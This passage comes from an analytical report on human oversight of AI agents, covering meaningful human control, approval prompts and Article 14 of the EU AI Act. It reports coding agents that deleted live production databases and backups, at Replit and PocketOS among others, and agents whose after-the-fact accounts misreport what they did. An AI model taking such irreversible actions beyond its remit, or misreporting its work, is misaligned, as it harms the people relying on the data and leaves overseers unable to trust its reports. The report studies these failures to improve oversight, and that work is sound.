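The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups from view. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and that Saturday Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

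Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and writes that every Railway token gives full access. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the token allowed far more than its purpose required. Railway recovered the data and changed its API so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours, as they already could on its dashboard.

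### What the three deletions have in common

Each agent issued valid commands, and the software carried them out correctly. The mistakes were about what the commands would act on. The Replit agent worked on a database that was also the live one, Claude Code's command followed a swapped state file, and the Cursor agent treated a live volume as part of staging. These mistakes produced no error messages, so the tracking layer had nothing to correct.

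More permission prompts would not necessarily have prevented the losses, because the people also lacked important facts. SaaStr thought it had two separate databases when it had only one, and Crane didn't know what the token could do. Grigorev read a plain description of what the agent intended to do and had time to stop it, but didn't know the fact that made the action dangerous.

Data & Society's primer on oversight, as summarized by the Social Science Research Council, lists four requirements: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. Grigorev lacked some of the required knowledge of the system, and Crane met none of the four requirements during the nine seconds at PocketOS.

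Most of the repairs work without anyone watching. Separate databases and narrower tokens apply a limit set at the targeting layer to individual actions. A 48-hour undo gives the slower layers time to respond. When deletion is immediate, only feedforward control is left, so the person has to be right beforehand.

Lemkin and Crane each asked the agent involved to explain its actions. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, quotes the Replit agent as writing that it had "panicked". Crane's Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weaker evidence than the confession Crane takes it to be, because the agent wrote it afterward in answer to a question, and agents also misreport their actions in ordinary closing messages. The command the agent sent is more reliable evidence. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude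 wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

### What published failures cannot show

These three cases can't show how often such failures happen, because no one has counted the sessions in which an agent with the same access did no harm or somebody stopped it in time. It is also hard to judge from them how much the broken links matter. Many users may have worked for months with a shared database and an unenforceable freeze and lost nothing, but such cases go unreported. There is also no comparison with people, who delete live databases by mistake too.

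Published incidents probably also understate failures at the targeting layer. A deletion is sudden and easy to recognise, and all three victims were willing to write about it. When an agent pursues slightly the wrong goal for weeks, the damage is harder to notice and less interesting to read about. All three cases involved coding agents, so they provide no evidence about agents that work through a screen.

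Public incident records can also preserve an early version of events. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, reports significant data loss. That matches Crane's post, written while the data was still missing, but Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data.

Some larger failures are reported in too little detail to analyse by layer. In March 2026 Amazon had two outages within three days, each lasting roughly six hours. The technology publisher O'Reilly cites public reporting that linked the outages to AI-assisted code shipped without governance checkpoints. That link doesn't establish who planned the changes, what the reviewers saw or whether an agent acted alone.

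### Experiments that vary how far people take part

A controlled experiment can supply the comparison group that incident reports lack. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent drafted a plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. The four versions of the experiment closely resemble the arrangements described earlier for the invoice bug and the toner order.

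| Who planned | Who took part in the execution | What the person could do | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | Judge the plan and the result | Goal and final check |
| Agent and person | Agent | Edit, add, delete or split steps of the plan | Agreed plan, without the right to interrupt |
| Agent | Agent and person | Approve each action, comment on it or replace it | Every action approved |
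| Agent and person | Agent and person | All of these | A combination of the two |

Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes in execution, which could improve the results. The agents worked well when they had a good plan and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But taking part also raised people's mental workload and lowered their confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks people made the plan worse.

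He and colleagues had expected that people who worked on a plan would judge it better. They counted trust as well calibrated if a person trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. Taking part in either stage did not improve calibration. They suggest that plausible plans misled people, which fits the interviews with developers, some of whom took a sensible-looking plan as evidence that the work was sound.

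An apparent effect of risk in this experiment could be an effect of plan quality, because the three high-risk tasks all began with an imperfect plan and the three low-risk tasks all began with a correct one. Editing can improve an imperfect plan but can only preserve or worsen a correct one. The researchers also gave participants their goals, so the experiment varied control only at the lower three layers. Its agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025. Stronger agents leave people fewer errors to repair, though those errors may be harder to spot.

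Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant comes closer to testing the targeting layer, because one group set its limits in advance. That group blocked less overreach than the group that approved every action, and this was also true among the first 94 participants, before Yan added people outside the random assignment. Among those 94, the group with its own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (95% interval 10 to 40 points) and completed about 4 points more of the necessary actions. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 16 of the 94 had written rules. Still, setting limits in advance did not replace judgement at the moment of action.

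Studies of other systems mostly favour keeping people involved. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work on three research systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people and agents together outperformed agents alone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* cites a study that connects developers' success with agents to active, repeated involvement. It also notes that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks and that few studies follow people's real work.

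*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can direct work from a high level. Vibe coding means producing software by describing it in ordinary language instead of writing code. The paper reports 20 experiments with 737 participants, comparing groups led by people, groups led by AI, and mixed groups. High-level instructions from people worked well, while instructions from AI often caused performance to collapse. In the best mixed groups, people gave the instructions and AI evaluated the results.

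On the ECOM layers, the people in those groups did the targeting and part of the planning, and the machines did the coding and much of the checking. This division looks very different from the one at Replit, where Lemkin also gave instructions in ordinary language. In the experiments, people could keep giving instructions as results came back, and a mistaken evaluation wouldn't have destroyed a live database.

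There is much less field evidence for working this way. Even for a promising example such as Mozilla's security fixes, no published record shows who chose the targets, who reviewed the fixes or how many attempts failed.

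## Does setting the goals amount to meaningful human control?

A person who sets a goal, leaves and later checks the result has decided what an agent works towards, but may or may not control the work. ECOM can't settle this because it only covers whether the joint system is in control. The question is one of meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 and others demanded that humans, not computers, stay in control of decisions about lethal force.

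### The reasons condition and the tracing condition

The demand for meaningful human control won wide agreement before anyone had explained in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to explain it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and meant their account to cover other machines too, such as self-driving cars. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person who only pushes a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They add that deliberately causing a result is not enough either if the person can't judge what the machine can do.

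Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to go out and help someone, but can't, is not responding to that reason. Someone who settles a question by tossing a coin has made the coin toss their own method and is responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to people who act through machines.

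The reasons condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, however many layers of software lie between them and the effects. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. For example, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies gave the right answers by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

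This condition is called "tracking" in the paper, but in this report the word means ECOM's fastest layer. The two have little to do with each other. An agent may click accurately every time and correct every typing slip, and still ignore its user's reason for the task.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them accountable for those effects. The authors compare this with a driver who is too drunk to steer but still responsible for a crash, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

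The condition isn't met if two people each have half of the required understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. PocketOS looks like a civilian case, since Railway knew what its access tokens allowed while Crane answered to the customers.

Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but meeting them doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is clearly guilty for that reason. The reasons condition also leaves open whose reasons count, which may be those of the operator, the designer or the legislator. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the condition easier to apply by requiring a system to respond to considerations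 that really count for or against an action, not just to whatever moves the person in charge. For example, a manager who doesn't care about the firm's list of approved suppliers still has a reason to stick to it.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight, which people often confuse. Control is operational: someone either sets limits beforehand that software enforces or makes decisions during the work. Oversight belongs to policy and governance, or comes after the work, when people look for failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid further failures. It can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control.

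In these terms, giving an agent read-only access to the invoices is control, and reading the toner receipt is oversight. Setting a goal is harder to classify, because a goal is a means of control only if it restricts what the agent does. Otherwise, it is a standard for judging the result.

The answer also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector, which can be described as an automatic line under oversight or as a larger system with a human in the loop. Similarly, a developer who rejects a bad fix before release both oversees the agent and controls what reaches customers.

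The label doesn't change how many errors the person catches. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage × detection × remediation as a rough measure. If a team's checks cover 80% of an agent's changes and find 60% of the errors in them, and the team can repair 90% of what it finds, it deals with about 43% of all errors. In their view, a firm has to argue that its arrangement is good enough for the particular risk, and saying it has a human in the loop shows nothing by itself.

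### The case that goals are enough

Managers have long controlled other people's work through goals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites the management writer Peter Drucker, who described a manager as setting goals and constraints beforehand, staying out of the way during the work and assessing the performance afterwards. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the older example of horse riding, in which the rider chooses the direction and pace, and the horse decides where to put its feet.

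Flemisch and colleagues also note that people don't ride tigers, because some intelligent partners cooperate better than others. Baum and colleagues have a similar worry about Drucker's model, which works because employees pick up a profession's standards and an organisation's unwritten rules, and because a manager can ask whether they see why something matters. An AI agent has no comparable career, and a good answer from it doesn't guarantee that its later behaviour will change.

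This seems too pessimistic about what agents know. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about what accountants expect of invoices, and users can ask them about it. It is less clear that they apply that knowledge unprompted. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models handle neatly presented ethical cases well but struggle to pick out the morally relevant details in noisy ones. Delegation between people is imperfect too. Manheim and Homewood cite a study which found that a company board can't fully achieve control, monitoring and oversight together.

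A further argument is that people care about outcomes, so someone who wants correct monthly totals doesn't mind which function the agent edits. This is mostly true of the invoice bug and the toner, but it fails in an example from Baum and colleagues. An agent manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. In one week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor considers mentoring students an important part of the job and would reject this pattern, but would find nothing wrong with any single refusal.

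The professor could have treated the pattern as part of the outcome and asked for a different one, but the goal would then be much longer than anyone writes at the start. A longer goal also wouldn't solve the husky problem, since an outcome can be right for the wrong reason. If the agent left the stored invoices alone only because editing the calculation happened to be easier this time, the restriction had no effect, and the agent may edit the invoices when it fixes the next bug.

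Defenders of goal-level control also say that being able to intervene matters more than approving each step. People disagree about weapons in the same way. The robotics scholar Peter Asaro and others hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it starts. Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control without this if they follow proper targeting procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon.

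Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because people can have control in the moral sense from a distance in space and time. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, since a general would have to know how accurate the weapon is, how it behaves in that place, how robust its software is, and whether the staff could switch it off immediately.

Manheim and Homewood write that overseeing a language model's code changes in real time is not meaningful, because even the developers of a complex system often don't understand the effects of a change. This is a reason to doubt the value of approving each coding step. Unit tests and formal proofs can check code changes better.

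People who have the right to intervene also need enough time to use it. On 6 May 2010, stock-trading programs contributed to a sudden market crash, even though every trader had a goal and an off-switch. Flemisch and colleagues use the crash as an example of machines acting faster than people could manage.

### The case against

The layers below have to interpret a goal before they can act on it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) draws on requirements engineering, which turns what people want into specifications. Unless someone translates a goal into duties and conditions on particular operations, it can be unclear who is responsible for achieving it. Baum and colleagues describe how this translation can go wrong. A self-driving car may brake, merge and yield to pedestrians perfectly but still not serve its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

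Their remedy is a written agenda with four kinds of content. For the toner, it might look like this:

- Purpose: keep the office printer working.
- Boundaries: one approved supplier, at most £80 including delivery.
- Considerations: prefer a recycled cartridge if the price is similar.
- Escalation: ask if nothing suitable is in stock.

The person inspects what the agent did under the agenda, finds out what they forgot to include, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to list every reason in advance, but they insist that the agenda counts only if changing it changes the agent's behaviour. A developer could test this by giving an agent the same bug on two copies of the program, once with the restriction on stored invoices and once with permission to change them. They would choose a bug that is easiest to fix by rewriting the dates. If the agent behaves identically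 both times, the restriction has no effect.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it relies on much more than setting goals. Someone who writes an agenda, reads the agent's record and rewrites the agenda is doing much of the monitoring as well as the targeting.

People far from the work also get feedback late and filtered, so Hollnagel concludes that managers can't be in the loop as much as they might hope.

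One developer with one agent is much closer to the work than a manager in Hollnagel's organisations, and can have test results within minutes. The objection is stronger for an outer loop that runs every night, and for a department head whose staff each supervise several agents. The agent's own summary filters what even the single developer sees, but independent tests and logs can remove that filter.

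The hardest objection comes from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which can also be put in numbers. Let *D* be the number of different disturbances that can occur and *R* the number of different responses the controller has. If no single response makes two different disturbances end the same way, then

number of different outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*

If twelve different faults could make the monthly totals wrong and the developer knows three kinds of repair, at least four different outcomes remain, and at most one is the correct total.

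An agent can draw on far more repairs than the developer can, so it helps the joint system control the billing program. But the developer must now also control the agent, and every new ability adds to what it might do. Hollnagel connects the law with Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. So someone who wants to steer an agent needs a fairly accurate idea of how it behaves, including how it fails.

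The first reply is that a person with a veto doesn't need a different response for every fault. Rejecting a change leaves the program as it was, whatever was wrong with the change, so the formula's assumption doesn't hold for refusals. A developer can therefore protect the invoices from faults they don't understand. But a developer who rejects everything gets no fix, and rejecting only the bad changes requires recognising them.

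People can also reduce the number of disturbances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians could remain under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Read-only access, tests that block a release, and a sandbox without a network connection do the same for an agent. Manheim and Homewood count such programmed limits as control exercised in advance, and note that this is sometimes the only option because a system is too fast or human attention is too expensive. A person who only sets goals may therefore have a good deal of control at the lower layers, if they or somebody else built the limits first.

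Control in advance works only against dangers that somebody thought of. Hollnagel calls the ability to foresee the important aspects of the future being planned for "requisite imagination". Past events and designers' imagination cover a small part of what can happen, which he says is why constitutions need amendments. At Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the most useful limits were added after the deletions. Manheim and Homewood make the same point with control theory, in which controlling a system requires knowing it and getting enough feedback from it. No one can design reliable limits if the context changes or nobody restricts the scope of action. These requirements are much easier to meet for an agent that fixes one kind of bug in one program than for a general assistant with access to someone's whole digital life.

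It also matters who built the limits. If Anthropic's engineers decide which commands Claude Code blocks, they have some of the control over the invoice task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this, since the relevant people may be anywhere along the chain. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that control through a chain makes it critical for the system to capture people's reasons accurately. We should also ask who in the chain both understands the agent and expects to answer for the invoices. Anthropic knows the agent and the developer answers for the invoices, so each can easily assume that the other has dealt with the danger.

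### When the system is in control and the person is not

Suppose an agent fixes the invoice bug overnight. The totals are right, the stored invoices are untouched and the tests pass. The developer, who stopped reading the changes months ago, releases the fix. By Hollnagel's definition, the joint system was in control, since nothing unwanted happened and the agent could have dealt with the likely problems. But the developer was not governing the system. If the firm had a reason to leave last year's totals as they were, because the tax office already had them, the agent would have had no way to learn this under the arrangement, and the developer wouldn't have noticed.

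Someone could also have meaningful control in a system that fails. A developer may know that an agent often mishandles time zones, run it anyway on a copy of the program and get wrong totals. The joint system failed, but the developer understood the risk, accepted it and can answer for the result.

This is why a record of success doesn't show that a person has meaningful control. If an agent fixed 99 bugs out of 100 without help, the joint system would be doing very well, but its record would contain almost no cases where a person's judgement changed the result. As agents improve, the joint system is in control more often, but there is less evidence that people are in control.

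Flemisch and colleagues draw a related distinction between effective and meaningful control. In their example, a drug dealer may control an attack dog effectively, while a police officer with a well-trained dog has control that is both effective and meaningful, because they take meaningful control to include social and ethical standards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably say that the dealer has meaningful control too, because their conditions allow bad goals. The difference matters for responsibility, because the dealer would have an excuse if bad purposes removed meaningful control.

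Baum and colleagues argue that a person who deploys an agent must answer for the harm it causes even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That gives the victims someone to turn to, but it doesn't prove that the person was in control, because people can owe an explanation for something they had no practical way of steering. Baum and colleagues seem to accept this, since they don't think it is enough to go through the motions of writing rules and reading logs, and they think people should postpone deploying a system that nobody can really oversee.

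### What goal-level control needs

These arguments suggest that setting goals can amount to meaningful control if five conditions hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't list these conditions, but the first follows from their reasons condition and the last two mostly from their tracing condition. The second and third are needed because a person has to be able to act on what they understand.

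**The agent understands the goal as the person meant it**, including its limits and trade-offs. If parts are unclear, it is enough for the agent to know which ones and ask about them.

**The evidence doesn't come only from the agent.** The person needs some evidence that the agent can't write, such as the results of a test run by other software, a bank statement or a customer's feedback. Manheim and Homewood consider failure detection the one indispensable requirement of oversight, and a person who reads only the agent's report can't detect the failures it leaves out.

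**There is time to stop before an effect becomes irreversible.** Someone has to be able to notice a problem and react before the harm can no longer be undone. An undo function gives them more time. Banks, for example, can catch some fraud in time to reverse the payment.

**The person is competent to judge.** The person needs to know the subject and how the agent tends to fail. Competence can fade without practice, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest regularly working without the agent. They answer the objection that people will simply adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise.

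**The person has real authority.** They must be able to say no and have that decision hold. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent not be someone who benefits from approving its output, and that employers drop targets that penalize careful review. More generally, Flemisch and colleagues write that if others influence a situation too strongly, a person can still have influence over it, but it no longer makes sense to call that control.

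All five are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would expect a care robot to respond more sensitively to a user's distress than a shop robot.

### The invoices and the toner again

Suppose in both tasks the person sets a goal and checks only the finished result. The coding agent works on a copy of the billing program, and the computer-use agent places the order by itself.

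| Condition | Invoice bug | Toner order |
|---|---|---|
| Goal understood as meant | Partly: the restriction is explicit, but not whether to correct closed years | Partly: nobody said whether £80 includes delivery |
| Evidence from outside the agent | Yes, if other software runs the tests and compares the stored invoices with a backup | Yes: the supplier's receipt, and later the cartridge itself |
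| Time to stop | Yes, until the release | No, unless the supplier accepts cancellations |
| Competence to judge | Yes, if the developer knows which totals are right, or asks an accountant | Yes, if the manager knows the printer |
| Real authority | Yes, if the developer may delay the release | Yes, within the manager's own budget |

The developer can have meaningful control over the invoice fix without approving any commands. Most of that control comes from arrangements made beforehand: the separate copy, the independent tests and the right to hold back the release.

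The manager understands the purchase far better than the developer understands the code, but has too little time to stop it. A payment card with an £80 limit would help without requiring any approval, because the bank would decline an £82 bill whether or not the agent had counted the delivery charge. The limit wouldn't prevent the agent from buying a cartridge for the wrong printer.

The manager may reasonably not care, since a wrong cartridge means sending an email and losing perhaps £80. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses of AI need neither control nor oversight, as long as somebody considers the downsides instead of assuming they don't matter. A firm could decide that toner isn't worth anyone's attention, but it should then say so and not describe the manager as the human in the loop.

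### What approvals add

Requiring approvals as well as setting goals mainly gives the manager time to stop the agent. If the agent must ask before the final click, the order can't take effect until the manager has had a chance to refuse. For the toner, that one approval supplies the missing condition. If the prompt shows the supplier's own checkout page instead of the agent's description of it, the manager also gets independent evidence.

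For the invoice bug, an approval before the agent writes to the live database or releases the fix would do the same. Approving every command in the separate copy adds almost nothing, because the developer can easily reject the whole result later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work before presenting it and stops for explicit verification before consequential steps.

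Approving commands doesn't make a person competent to judge them, and it can wear down the attention that judging requires. Manheim and Homewood's measure multiplies coverage and remediation by the share of dangerous commands that people notice. If a prompt appears before every command and the person can stop whatever they catch, coverage and remediation are both 100%. The measure then equals the share noticed, which was 13.6% among Anthropic's paid testers.

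An approval can also go out of date. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent may revise its plan after getting permission, and a delayed operation may run after its approval has expired. If the manager approves an order at £74 and the price rises before the agent clicks, the approval no longer covers the purchase. The harness would need to tie the approval to the exact item, seller and price, much as MewDesign ties each approval to one version of the work.

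Another, less visible problem is that it becomes natural to blame the person who clicked "approve" for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible without the knowledge, capacity and opportunity that control requires can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Someone who approves a hundred commands a day without being able to understand them has their name on the record but no control, much like the person who pushes a button when the light comes on.

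Mitchell and colleagues also see a risk for later models. If makers treat approvals as a sign that the agent did well and train on them, careless approvals may teach models to write plans that are easy to skim. A firm can test whether approvals are working by planting known errors and seeing whether people catch them. But it would also be monitoring its staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such data can end up in performance reviews.

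### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only high-risk AI systems. Baum and colleagues report that the oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The 2024 text requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match. For other high-risk systems, a firm could in principle satisfy Article 14 without anyone approving each action.

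The abilities that Article 14 requires overseers to have match the five conditions quite well, with one exception.

| Condition | What the AI Act asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal understood as meant | Nothing directly | Whether an agent's reading of a goal is the person's |
| Evidence from outside the agent | The overseer can monitor the system, detect anomalies and interpret its output | Whether the information may come from the agent itself |
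| Time to stop | The overseer can intervene, override the output and reverse it | How much time there must be |
| Competence to judge | The overseer understands the system's abilities and limits and stays alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily) | Whether people manage this during a normal working day |
| Real authority | The overseer can disregard the output, and a separate article requires competence, training and authority | Whether the employer rewards or punishes its use |

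The exception probably exists because lawmakers wrote the rules mainly for systems that produce a score or recommendation at a recognisable moment, and such systems don't interpret goals. Baum and colleagues propose reading the duty to detect "unexpected performance" as covering patterns across many actions. Under that reading, if the system were high-risk, the professor would need to be able to see that the agent was turning away students.

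Manheim and Homewood criticize the Act for asserting without evidence that oversight works and for leaving standards bodies to define it. By their definitions, the title of Article 14, "Human oversight", is partly wrong, because intervening in a system or overriding it during operation is control. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

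The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026, and it concerns quality management. Developers of agents for high-risk uses therefore cannot yet rely on a harmonised standard for human oversight.

The delay is one reason the European Union postponed the Act's high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI of 8 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly gained time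 for itself. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which is nearly the opposite of Mitchell and colleagues' objection.

Fixing a billing program and ordering toner aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't cover either task even after 2027. It would apply if the firm used its computer-use agent to sort job applications. A personnel manager who only set the goal "find the five best candidates" and read the shortlist would not see whom the agent had rejected or why. The firm would have to change that before December 2027, at the least by showing the manager the rejected applications and providing a practical way to put someone back on the shortlist.
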